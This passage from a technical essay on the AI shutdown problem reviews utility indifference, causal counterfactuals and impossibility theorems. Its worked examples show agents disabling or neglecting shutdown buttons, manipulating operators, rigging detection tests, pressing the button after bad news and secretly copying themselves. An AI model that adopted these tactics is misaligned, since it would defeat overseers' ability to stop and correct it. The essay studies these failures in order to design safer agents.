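Arbital's entry on Armstrong's proposal credits this diagnosis to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of his co-authors in 2015. They blame the minus sign in front of U<sub>S</sub> in the compensation. A system that subtracts a utility function gains from whatever lowers that function's value. Here the subtracted term exactly cancels the ordinary one, so the agent behaves as if U<sub>N</sub> were its whole utility function.

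An agent that makes many decisions has to recalculate the compensation as it goes, and the entry describes two possible results. If the agent's present utility function ignores the later recalculations, the agent disapproves of its future versions because they will use a different number. If the utility function includes them, anything that lowers the utility of a future shutdown raises the future compensation by the same amount. An agent that can rewrite its own code then loses nothing by deleting its shutdown function, and will do so if that saves a little memory.

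The programmers can't just drop the subtraction, because it removes the agent's reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues consider this defect harder to fix than the others they found, since the refund is central to the balancing. They also see a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a U<sub>N</sub> maximizer until the press has to take the extra 0.1, so it cannot give up that 0.1 to keep its machines obedient. They mention a later version of Armstrong's technique that avoids this failure, but the agent still acts as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

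### When indifference does produce obedience

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) worked out what else must be true for an indifferent agent to be safe to shut down. In their model, the agent acts, a human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the agent acts again. A separate variable records whether the agent and all its subagents have stopped, so the model can represent an agent that tries to obey and fails.

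They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties. It is obedient, meaning a request always leads to a complete shutdown. It keeps the human vigilant, meaning she asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her. It is also cautious, meaning that stopping it would not leave her worse off than some neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable. If the laboratory agent took over the cooling of a store of dangerous viruses, nobody would dare to press its button, even if the button worked.

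Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weaker form of this property, with obedience only to the requests that the human actually makes, under four conditions:

1. Every first step that is best for the normal task leaves the human vigilant.
2. Every such step leaves the agent able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, a request and the absence of one both remain possible.
4. Shutting down never leaves the human worse off than the baseline.

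The construction site violates the second condition. The best first step for the normal task was to write software that ignores the button, and no later action could make the shutdown complete. The proof relies on a heavy penalty for failing to shut down, but with the compensation in place, this penalty affects only what the agent does after the request. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what a designer must guarantee by means other than the compensation.

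The first condition can fail even when the button works perfectly. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an operator is equally likely to want the agent shut down or left running. If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for what she wants. If it manipulates her, it gets more reward for normal work, but she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants. The indifferent agent manipulates her and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. When she wants a shutdown and fails to ask, her utility is −4, and her average utility is −1/4, so she would be better off with no agent. The agent manipulates her to get the extra reward for normal work, and the compensation removes only the motive to change the chance of a press.

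Causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor analysed in 2016, repairs the second condition. The agent considers a world in which someone gives the shutdown instruction and a world in which nobody does, assigns each a fixed weight, and ignores any influence it might have on which one occurs. With equal weights, software that obeys the button scores about 50 at the construction site and software that ignores it scores −450, so the agent gives up the 0.1. Carey and Everitt show that this agent will avoid building subagents that can't be shut down, as long as some obedient plan exists, but that it also fails in their example of a manipulated operator.

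### A broken button in the reward module

The same defect appears when programmers write the compensation into a reward module. Suppose the laboratory agent's critic estimates the agent's future reward at 100, and three robot arms run on software the agent wrote. When someone presses the button, the module gives a reward of 100 and the agent's own program stops. The prediction error is 100 − 100 = 0 whether the arms also stop or carry on pipetting. The module receives no information about the arms, so the critic can't learn that it matters whether they stop.

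The programmers could connect the arms to the module and reward the agent with 5 when all three stop. But under Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule, the module subtracts its estimate of the reward after the press from the reward it gives at the press. While the arms work, it gives 95 at the press and 5 when they halt. Once its estimate reflects that the arms no longer stop, it gives 100 at the press and nothing afterwards, so the total is 100 either way.

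Subtracting a fixed 5 would avoid this. A press with faulty arms would then give the agent only 95, so if the chance of a press is 0.1, the fault would lower its expected reward by 0.5. The agent would accept a repair that reduced its reward by 0.4. However, it could also avoid the loss by preventing the press. If it could persuade the programmer not to press the button by reassuring her, and this reduced its reward by only 0.2, it would do that and leave the arms broken.

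Some faults would even benefit the agent. Suppose the wire to the module works, but the relay that cuts the power has failed. The agent receives 100 for the future it was supposed to lose and then keeps that future, so it is rewarded twice, as in a badly designed drill. The module can't withhold the reward until shutdown is confirmed, because a stopped agent can't learn from a reward. It could subtract the 100 if the agent were still running a minute later, but that would only make the agent indifferent again to whether the relay works.

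When the reward corrections are set correctly, the agent has no motive to sabotage its button, but it will let the button decay. If the equipment has a 1 percent chance of failing each month and nobody else maintains it, the chance that it still works after five years is about 55 percent. The agent may also remove the button by accident. If it can gain a little reward by redesigning the laboratory's power supply, it won't check whether the new design still has a cut-off.

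### Paying for upkeep

Adding a separate reward for upkeep, while leaving the compensation unchanged, may not stop the agent from breaking the button. Suppose the module subtracts 50 whenever the agent is found to have broken the button, and a broken button has a 10 percent chance of being found. Breaking the button then has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the agent breaks it whenever it would gain more than 5.

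A penalty of 500 would raise this threshold to 50, but only if the agent could not change the chance of detection, and it can. Suppose the penalty is 50 and the agent would gain 3 by breaking the button, which is less than the expected penalty of 5. Rigging the test light to stay green would reduce that gain by 1 but cut the chance of detection to 1 percent. Breaking the button and rigging the light would then bring 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent does both, although it would have had no reason to rig the light without the penalty.

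Soares and colleagues raise this objection to penalties in general. They write that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, engineers shouldn't add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

The programmers could instead make a working button the agent's first priority. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend resources verifying, over and over, that it could shut down. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an unnoticed fault, and each check halves that chance but lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. With a penalty of 50 for a fault, only the first five checks are worthwhile. If a working button has absolute priority, every further check is worthwhile, because the chance of a fault never reaches zero.

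A finite upkeep reward therefore assigns a limited value to keeping the button working. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying correctable, and the programmers would have to set that value before knowing what the agent might one day gain by ignoring the button.

### Learning not to get caught

Calculations about inspections assume the agent already knows the odds. Byrnes is more concerned with what an agent learns from such a reward. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, meaning the agent's actions and the state of the world. The upkeep penalty is behaviorist, as are almost all the reward functions in the research literature.

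A learning algorithm, he argues, cannot distinguish a penalty for stealing from a penalty for getting caught stealing. Because some thefts go unnoticed, the rule "don't steal" predicts the reward less accurately than "don't get caught stealing", which predicts it every time. The agent's motivation therefore gradually shifts to the second rule. The critic of the laboratory agent would change in the same way. At first it might associate a broken button with an average penalty of 5. As it learned to tell when an inspector would notice, it would instead predict a penalty of 50 for a fault that somebody finds and 0 for one that nobody finds.

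Byrnes worries most about an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it could get away with it, so that the copy could gather money and power. The copy would be a successor without a shutdown button. He concedes that his argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy, but he responds to several reasons for expecting it to fail here.

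Byrnes recommends traps as a check on an agent, but not as a way to form its desires. To set a trap, programmers would give the agent an apparently unobserved chance to cut the wire and penalize it for trying. One hope is that the penalty would teach the agent not to want to cut the wire. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished after several escapes. The prisoner has learned which escapes fail, but he wants to be free as much as before. If a riot later left the gates open and a bus waiting outside, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell.

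Another hope is that the agent will learn to keep the button working without exceptions, because learning favours simple rules. Byrnes replies that even present-day programs learn exceptions when the reward depends on them. For example, a program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

Paul Christiano, known for his work on training AI from human feedback, has suggested making the reward function smarter as the agent gets smarter. Byrnes takes this to mean that other AIs would help to watch the agent. He grants that they might keep it from drifting far into deception, but he thinks they would still miss something, and an agent held back by fear of detection would exploit whatever they missed. The other AIs might also have the same motives as the agent.

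Developers have also trained language models on human feedback for years without producing programs that plot to escape. Byrnes thinks this is because the reinforcement learning involved is weak. Most of a language model's ability comes from predicting text, and developers limit how far the feedback can change it. A brain-like agent would get its abilities from reinforcement learning, so the same limit would leave it unable to do much.

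His argument applies less to the button's hardware than to lying or stealing. Engineers can send a test pulse through the wire every second, and if that exposes 99 percent of faults, a penalty of 50 deters any gain below 49.5. When detection is almost certain, an agent that wants to avoid getting caught behaves much like one that wants the button to work. The difference matters for parts of shutdown that a pulse can't test, such as whether the agent has hidden a copy of itself on a rented server.

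### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward function that also depends on what the agent is thinking. He believes human social instincts work this way, with the steering subsystem receiving a rough reading of a person's thoughts and rewarding some of them directly.

*Self-dialogue* (2025), an argument between its author's optimistic and pessimistic sides, explains why good motives don't last if the reward ignores them. Suppose an agent earns reward for saying something it believes. Sooner or later it will say something it is only 95 percent sure of and earn as much, and then something it is 90 percent sure of. After enough such cases, the critic values the statement rather than the belief behind it. An agent can avoid trying a dangerous action, as a person can avoid trying cigarettes, but it can hardly avoid having slightly different thoughts. If the reward depended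 on the motive, the less sincere statements would earn less.

*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes how this could work in a person. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and wants Hugh to think well of him. Alex could trick Hugh into believing he is honest, and the real Hugh would be pleased. But Alex evaluates the plan now, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. Thinking about the trick immediately feels unpleasant, so Alex tends to drop it even if he is sure it would succeed. Byrnes calls the innate source of this feeling "Approval Reward", which also produces pride in one's own character.

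A reward module could treat the button similarly, though Byrnes doesn't propose this use. Programmers would train a narrow predictor, like the shutdown predictor described earlier, to recognize when the agent is thinking that nobody can stop it any more. Suppose the critic rates a plan to bypass the cut-off at 103, against 100 for leaving it alone. The predictor responds while the agent is still considering the plan, the module subtracts 20 regardless of the chance of detection, and the planner moves on to something else.

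But the predictor is also imperfect. If it responds to "bypassing the cut-off" but not to "simplifying the power supply", the agent gets more reward when it thinks of the same plan in the second way. By the reasoning of *Self-dialogue*, the critic would learn to value thoughts that the predictor misses more highly, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A thought-based reward checks every plan before the agent acts, which an inspector can't do, but it doesn't remove the incentive to find gaps in the predictor.

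The *Act-based* post describes two further difficulties, which it takes from the researcher Abram Demski. A programmer cannot judge millions of plans herself, so a learned substitute has to judge them, and its judgments may differ from hers. The substitute also knows no more than she does. If the agent considers a power supply that relies on physics she does not know, the substitute cannot judge whether she could still switch the agent off. Byrnes offers no solution to either problem and tells a commenter that he has no plan for technical alignment.

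Byrnes is also unsure whether pride in good conduct would survive in an agent far more powerful than the people around it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues both sides. The pessimistic argument is that when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out, and an agent too clever to be caught would have no such thought to restrain it. The optimistic argument is that he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, yet will openly disagree with people who mind it, so he cares about honesty itself. He concludes that such motives can withstand a great imbalance of power, but only if they arise in the right way.

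Byrnes describes two ways a person may come to value something. People he admires may value it, or he may have liked it to begin with and come to see the liking as part of who he is. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI, because appearing honest earns as much admiration as being honest. He prefers the second, and thinks an innate dislike of confusion could grow into pride in telling the truth. An innate liking that would grow into pride in one's own shutdown button is hard to name. The nearest might be an engineer's satisfaction in equipment that passes its tests, but an agent could get that satisfaction from any equipment in the laboratory, not only from its button.

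### Whether programmers could specify the drive

Carey and Everitt show what an exact specification would look like. Their algorithm has the agent maximize its normal reward subject to three absolute constraints: obedience, the human's vigilance, and caution. The algorithm is sound by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the human. Programmers who could write that down could tell the agent to pursue it and would have much less need for a button. Obedience doesn't require knowing what is good for the human, although the agent still has to understand what counts as shutting down.

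A drive to maintain only the button's hardware is therefore the easiest to write, because the module can check that the wire carries a signal and that the relay opens, and it can reward both. But if the agent found another way to stay in operation, it would still be rewarded for the working signal and relay, even though the programmers could no longer stop it.

Talking the programmer out of pressing the button is the hardest of these ways to rule out. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes observes that people would count this as a failure of corrigibility just as much as disabling the button. But he doubts that anyone can define the difference between manipulating a person and giving her good advice. He thinks people draw the line by asking whether a decision came from someone's own free will, which they imagine as a cause that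 is not itself caused by anything. The better an agent understands the programmer, the more clearly it sees that all her decisions have causes, including things the agent has said. A drive against manipulation could therefore lose its meaning as the agent learned more.

Suppose the agent mentions that an important test will finish tomorrow morning, and the programmer decides not to press the button tonight. The remark was true and relevant, but it also kept the agent running. Byrnes reviews a proposal from the researcher Max Harms to compare the programmer's wishes with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and to penalize any difference. This would discourage the agent from telling her about the test. Another proposal would require the agent not to care what she concludes, but Byrnes thinks an agent can't explain anything difficult without caring whether the listener understands.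 He found no definition that would work for a brain-like AGI, and suspects that there may not be one.

He has also come to think that a generally corrigible assistant is the wrong target. In the 2026 *Notes*, he argues that an agent motivated by people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one motivated by their eventual approval would brainwash them. He would rather build an agent that wants to find and share the truth, and he calls corrigibility "strictly worse and harder". That judgment is about helpfulness in general, but a drive to keep one relay working requires much less.

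Whether even this modest drive would extend to successors depends on the kind of successor. If the agent runs a copy of its own code on another computer, the copy has the same reward module and the same drive. But the copy's module monitors its own wire, and unless someone has connected that wire to a button, the copy has nothing to maintain. The software for the robot arms has no reward module, so it will obey the button only if the original agent cares whether it does. This is a reason to attach the drive to the thought that nobody can stop the work, as well as to the state of one relay. Hudson's design, by contrast, covers successors explicitly.

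The programmers could include such cases in the drills, for example by having the agent build a small machine without a stop button and penalizing the thought of it. It is hard to predict how far the agent would generalize the lesson. Byrnes points to a similar uncertainty in human sympathy: people reliably feel it for family members and not for bacteria, but they disagree about flies. An agent trained on robot arms would probably apply the drive to a crane, but it might not apply it to a contract under which another company's AI finishes the project after the agent has shut down.

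## Pressing the button after bad news

An agent with utility indifference gains nothing by changing the probability that its shutdown button is pressed. It can still gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after some events and not others, which is a use its programmers didn't intend.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues demonstrate this with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing, so if the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it raises the agent's expected utility to 10.

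The agent values an action by what would follow if nobody pressed the button. Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the value without a press is 10. The compensation then makes tails followed by a press worth 10 as well, although tails alone was worth nothing.

Theorem 4 still holds. A device that pressed the button at random on half of all tosses would make a press just as likely as the arm does, but the unpressed tosses would still be half heads and half tails. The agent would value that device at 5, the same as watching, so it would give up nothing to build the device, whereas it would give up almost 5 to build the arm.

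The agent can apply the same trick to very unlikely prizes. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and wins 1,000 once in a million draws. Buying it normally loses the agent almost 2 on average. If an arm presses the button after every losing draw, the agent values buying the ticket at 998. The programmers will almost certainly end up with a losing ticket and an agent that has switched itself off.

Soares and colleagues add that an agent unable to reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed. The laboratory agent, for example, could start smashing equipment after each failed test.

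After good news, the agent has the opposite incentive, which is to prevent the button from being pressed. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, and the agent's expected utility is 0. Removing the arm raises it to 5. Likewise, if people tend to shut the agent down just after it gets what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change those people.

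### An approaching asteroid

Arbital's entry on Armstrong's proposal criticizes a related design with a higher-stakes example. That design weights normal utility without a press at 0.75 and shutdown utility after a press at 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. In the example, an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth. The AI takes control of its button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25 percent.

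Utility indifference leads to an even worse choice, because the agent plans as if no press will come. Suppose the asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth, a miss is worth 100, and a strike is worth 0. Doing nothing is then worth 1. Launching a rocket that costs 1 and deflects the asteroid half the time is worth 49.5. A commitment to press the button if the asteroid strikes is worth 100, and adding the rocket would lower this to 99. The agent therefore makes the commitment and doesn't launch the rocket, so the chance of a strike stays at 99 percent.

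### Settling the payment after the news

In the 2015 formula, the compensation depends on the agent's first action, not on what it observes afterwards. The arm gives the agent an advantage because the compensation after tails is no smaller than it would be after heads. A formula that took the observation into account would remove this advantage.

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post about MIRI's reasons for pessimism, illustrates such a formula with two people in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device calculates how many minutes Bob is from each place and adjusts his reward to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra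 £10.

The device also accounts for traffic at the time of the press. If a crowd has left Bob 40 minutes from the bridge, a press takes £10 away. His expected reward remains that of someone 40 minutes from the bridge, so he can't escape the bad news by getting the button pressed. The commenter considers the narrow problem of switching between two goals fully solved. Holtman's correction also prevents this escape, because it starts from the state of the world at the press. Applied to the coin, it would give nothing after tails, and the arm would be useless.

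This solution depends on a device that has the travel times. In a brain-like agent, the reward module would have to get them from the critic.

### The coin toss with a learning critic

Nobody appears to have worked through the coin example for a learning critic, but the result follows from the critic's learning rule. Suppose the agent has built the arm, the discount factor is 1, and each run ends after one toss. Heads gives a reward of 10. Tails triggers a press, and the module then gives a reward equal to the critic's estimate before the toss, which starts at 5.

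The average reward is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Once the critic has learned this, a press gives a reward of 7.5, and the average rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 8.75. The next values are 9.375 and 9.6875, and the estimate approaches 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining gap halves about every 14 tosses. The module eventually gives almost as much reward for tails as for heads, so the agent is right about its rewards.

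Extreme gambles become attractive more slowly. A fair estimate of the value of a 1 percent chance at a prize of 1,000 is 10. An arm that presses after every loss pushes the estimate towards 1,000, but it takes about 690 attempts to halve the gap between the estimate and 1,000. An agent with a written utility function counts the full benefit before its first attempt.

The module could instead read the critic's estimate after the coin has landed. If the critic correctly values tails at 0, the press gives a reward of 0, the average reward stays at 5, and the agent gains nothing from the arm. But if the critic wrongly values tails at 4, the press gives a reward of 4 and the average rises to 7. The prediction error at the press is 4 − 4 = 0, and because the press is certain to come, the critic gets no evidence to correct its mistake. Without the arm, the first tails would lower the estimate to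 3.6 and the second to 3.24.

| What the module pays after tails | Value without the arm | Value with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's estimate from before the toss | 5 | 7.5, rising towards 10 |
| Its estimate after the toss, if tails is correctly valued at 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Its estimate after the toss, if tails is wrongly valued at 4 | 5 | 7 |

An agent that has seen many coin tosses will probably value tails correctly, but it is less likely to do so for a new kind of bad news, such as the first letter from a regulator halting its research. The agent would gain most by arranging for the button to be pressed after the kinds of news that its critic overrates.

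The agent could also make the arm very fast. If the press arrives before the critic has processed the coin, the module reads the old estimate of 5 and the climb towards 10 resumes. The programmers could make the module wait a second before reading, but by then the critic may have processed the press too and lowered its estimate because a shutdown is coming. They would need an estimate that accounts for the tails but not the press, and the critic's single estimate of the whole situation doesn't separate the two.

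### Replacing "if" with "if we made it so"

Soares and colleagues think this fault may be fixable, unlike the agent's neglect of its successors. They compare it to the behaviour evidential decision theory recommends. That theory judges an action by what it would be evidence for, and the philosopher David Lewis criticized it for "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest replacing the condition "if nobody presses the button" with a counterfactual, "if something had kept the button from being pressed", but leave the details to later work.

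Once the arm exists, the agent can infer from an unpressed button that the coin landed heads. Forcing the button to stay up gives it no evidence about the coin, so heads still has a probability of one half. Under this second condition, the expected utility is 5 with or without the arm, and the agent has no reason to build it.

Arbital's entry examines two rules based on work by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. Under the first, the agent chooses a plan as if the probability of a press were fixed, but the plan must produce that same probability. In the asteroid case, no plan seems to qualify. If the agent assumes a 10 percent chance of a press, pressing only after a strike looks best, but that plan makes a press 99 percent likely. If it assumes 99 percent, pressing only after a miss looks best, which makes a press 1 percent likely. If it assumes 1 percent, the first plan looks best again.

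The second rule is the causal indifference described earlier, which cuts the links between the button and its causes. It removes the benefit of the arm, but according to the entry, it may fail in another way, because the agent can no longer account for real connections between the button and the rest of the world. Suppose a programmer always presses the button when she smells smoke. An agent following this rule would still plan for a smoke-filled laboratory in which nobody presses the button.

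### Events the agent cannot influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe three more methods. Each makes the reward depend on an "unriggable" event, their term for one whose probability the agent cannot change.

The **policy counterfactual** makes the agent's reward depend on whether an event would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, rather than on whether it did happen. The agent works out which starting states fit what it has observed, then calculates how likely the event would be from each of them under the default policy. Its own choices don't affect that calculation. For the robot at the concert venue, the default could be to check everyone's identification. The robot's reward for serving a drink would then depend on whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot had checked, and so on whether the visitor is an adult. The robot therefore gives wristbands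 and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

For a shutdown button, the question might be whether the programmer would have pressed it if the agent had stood idle all day. Building an arm wouldn't change the answer, but neither would most of the behaviour the button is meant to stop. If the agent starts doing something alarming and the programmer presses the button, she still wouldn't have pressed it for an idle agent, so the agent has no reason to obey. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that this method doesn't suit programmers who want real control over the agent.

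Their **causal counterfactual** is meant to provide that control. It uses two rare events that the agent can't influence, one that guarantees the real event happens and one that guarantees it doesn't. The agent's reward counts only when one of the two occurs, but the agent can't tell when that is. At the concert, a human checks one visitor in a hundred, and only those visitors affect the robot's reward for serving drinks. When the robot sees a wristband, it can rule out a minor whom the human has checked. Only a checked adult could then affect its reward, so it serves the drink.

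A version for shutdown could use a sealed random device that forces a press on 1 percent of nights and blocks all presses on another 1 percent. After a press, the agent knows the device didn't block it, so only the forced-press case counts, and in that case shutting down earns more reward. The arm brings no benefit, because on nights when the device blocks all presses, the coin still lands tails half the time.

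This version needs little from the world model, since the device can send its signal straight to the reward module. But it only works if the agent never identifies an ordinary night. If the agent sees the programmer's hand on the button and infers that the device didn't force this press, neither rare event can have happened. Its actions then can't affect its reward, so it has no reason to shut down. A learning critic would come to recognize any such clue, just as it would learn to tell when an inspector could notice a broken button. The critic would also have to learn from only the 2 percent of nights when the agent's actions affect its reward.

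The third method, **effective disbelief**, makes an agent act as if an event Z could never happen, by giving it the same constant reward whenever Z occurs. Its actions can't change its reward in those cases, so it plans only for the others. At the concert, Z could be "no human checks this visitor", which makes the robot treat everyone as if a human were about to check. The programmers need only a signal for Z and a constant, both easy to write into a reward module.

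However, Z has to be unriggable, and a button press isn't. Soares and colleagues showed that a constant reward for a press will make the agent either guard its button or press it. Programmers could instead choose a random event on the wire as Z, as Armstrong did with his quantum measurement. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that making an agent act as if an event won't happen also distorts its bets. If it acts as if a coin will never land heads, it will bet on tails at any odds.

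The policy counterfactual needs the most from the world model, which has to supply the probability of every starting state. A brain-like agent, which learns its model from experience, couldn't supply these for the day it was first switched on. The programmers could instead choose a recent starting point, such as this morning, and use the model to predict what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since then. But the reward module would have to recognize a press in that prediction, and an imagined press sends no signal from the button. The shutdown predictor described earlier might recognize it, though drills would have trained it on real presses. The prediction would also depend on what the agent had chosen to learn, so the agent might still be able to manipulate the event.

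### Bets about the button

Counterfactual reasoning removes the benefit of the arm, so that fault belongs to the 2015 formula. Another fault seems to belong to indifference itself. Audere (2023) proves in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* that no agent can always meet both of two attractive conditions without having circular preferences:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
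- **Weak indifference.** If one action is better than another when the event happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. It therefore never gives up utility just to change the probability of the event.

In Audere's example, the agent can bet on a war between Northland and Southland, but should not care who wins. It sends its bet by a courier so eloquent that whichever king he visits will probably surrender, leaving that country only a 10 percent chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

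| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, sane betting means backing Southland, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. Weak indifference then favours sending the same bet to Southland, because avoiding the fee makes the agent 0.1 better off whoever wins. If the courier is going to Southland, sane betting means backing Northland. Weak indifference then favours sending that bet to Northland, which is where the agent started. Audere shows that a similar circle exists for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

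An agent with utility indifference meets the second condition, so it must violate the first. In Audere's example, the agent accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses its button and destroys a million if somebody does. With a 90 percent chance of a press, the bet loses about 900,000 paperclips on average. The agent values the bet at +1 because it considers only the case without a press. The counterfactual rule, which forces the button to stay unpressed, doesn't help, because the bet still creates one paperclip in that case.

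A compensated critic would make the same mistake. Suppose continuing is worth 100, the bet adds 1 if there is no press, and the loss comes only after the shutdown. If the probability of a press is 0.9 and the module gives a reward equal to the critic's estimate V at each press, then V = 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × V. V settles at 101 because the critic learns only from the runs in which the agent wins the bet.

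Holtman's correction avoids this bet because it is calculated from the state after the press, when the million paperclips are effectively lost. The compensation falls by the same amount, so the agent turns the bet down. But an agent that already held such a bet would try to prevent a press. The agent bets sensibly on the button because it is now indifferent only to the change in its reward function, not to every effect of a press.

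Commenters questioned whether either condition is desirable. One imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence through careful studies or with a virus that also made people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If nobody is likely to press the button in either case, an AI that bets sanely would choose the virus because it works sooner. This is a good reason not to require the condition everywhere, but it doesn't make the paperclip bet any more sensible.

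Another commenter suggested an AI that cares only about what happens while a switch is on. This breaks the symmetry between the two countries and removes the circle from the example. Audere replied that such an AI would bet on the switch being on at any odds. The commenter accepted this, but said that an AI with a shutdown button shouldn't be planning for good outcomes for itself after a press anyway. Audere objected that the AI would then bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the button.

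A third commenter thought that a corrigible agent should want to be shut down when its users want that, and that indifference was therefore the wrong aim. Audere answered that being able to make agents indifferent to something could still help in building corrigible ones. Someone else pointed out that an agent whose wish to be shut down depends on its users' wishes would have a reason to influence those wishes.

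Audere doesn't conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. A solution could break one of the conditions in a limited, predictable way. Programmers might accept some bad bets by the agent if they could prevent large ones. But any long-term project that a shutdown would ruin is also a bet that no one will press the button.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley looks for the assumptions behind the whole problem. The First Theorem concerns a situation in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

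1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this prediction to choose now.
3. It doesn't mind manipulating the button as such.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it values equally makes no difference to it.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
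6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed.

The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two prospects, anything better than one must then also be better than the other. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It might discover zero to five facts in either a short run that ends in shutdown or a long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent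 can be indifferent in at most 6. In the rest, it prefers one run to the other, so it often cares whether someone presses the button.

The Third Theorem accounts for the time and resources that manipulating the button uses up. It assumes completeness, the same first and fifth conditions, and some patience, meaning that the agent will sometimes accept less now for more later. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same moment of shutdown. Under these assumptions, the agent will sometimes accept less at an early step to prevent or cause a button press at a later one.

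Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and places no value on a further step without discoveries. It will then give up the 50 facts if doing so prevents a shutdown before the second step.

Any agent that leaves its button alone must break at least one of these conditions. Thornley observes that Armstrong's compensation breaks the first. Suppose an agent can choose between a project worth 100 and one worth 60. The compensation makes a shutdown worth 100, so the agent prefers a shutdown to the smaller project. If the larger project becomes unavailable, the compensation falls to 60, and the agent becomes indifferent between a shutdown and the smaller project. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise but cites the faults that Soares and colleagues found in it.

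Programmers might instead try to break the third condition by training the agent to dislike manipulating its button. Thornley doubts they could be confident in the result. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to dislike blocking it but not learn to dislike building a decoy button, making threats or giving misleading arguments. Its dislike might also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity. Thornley proposes giving up completeness instead.

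### Whether these conditions describe a brain-like agent

Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also argued about whether such theorems describe real agents. One called the standard axioms of expected utility a dead end because they don't describe people, companies or language models and leave out the computation that decisions require. Another defended them as the best theory available and compared them to Newton's theory of gravity, which is useful despite its flaws. A critic of that comparison replied that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has an equally clear rule for when the axioms apply to a mind. Others thought that a capable agent might rewrite itself to satisfy the axioms, since an agent with circular preferences can lose resources through repeated trades.

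A brain-like agent partly fits the conditions by design. Its critic gives every plan a single number, so at any moment, given any two plans, it ranks one higher or scores them equally, and its rankings can't be circular. Thornley's second and third theorems rely on both properties. A person may lack the first, for example when they can't say whether one career is better than another.

The critic evaluates thoughts about plans, so it may give the same plan different scores when the agent thinks of it in different ways. This breaks the assumption that each prospect has one fixed place in the agent's ranking, but it doesn't make the button any safer. Suppose leaving the button alone scores 100, and a plan to disable it scores 99 under one description and 101 under another. The plan will go ahead if the planner finds the second description.

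## When the agent can alter its own reward module

The compensation works only while the reward module contains it. Programmers can edit the module, and an agent that writes software may learn to do the same. The agent in the cancer laboratory already programs its own robot arms, and its reward code may well be stored on a computer in the same building.

### Code, signal and estimate

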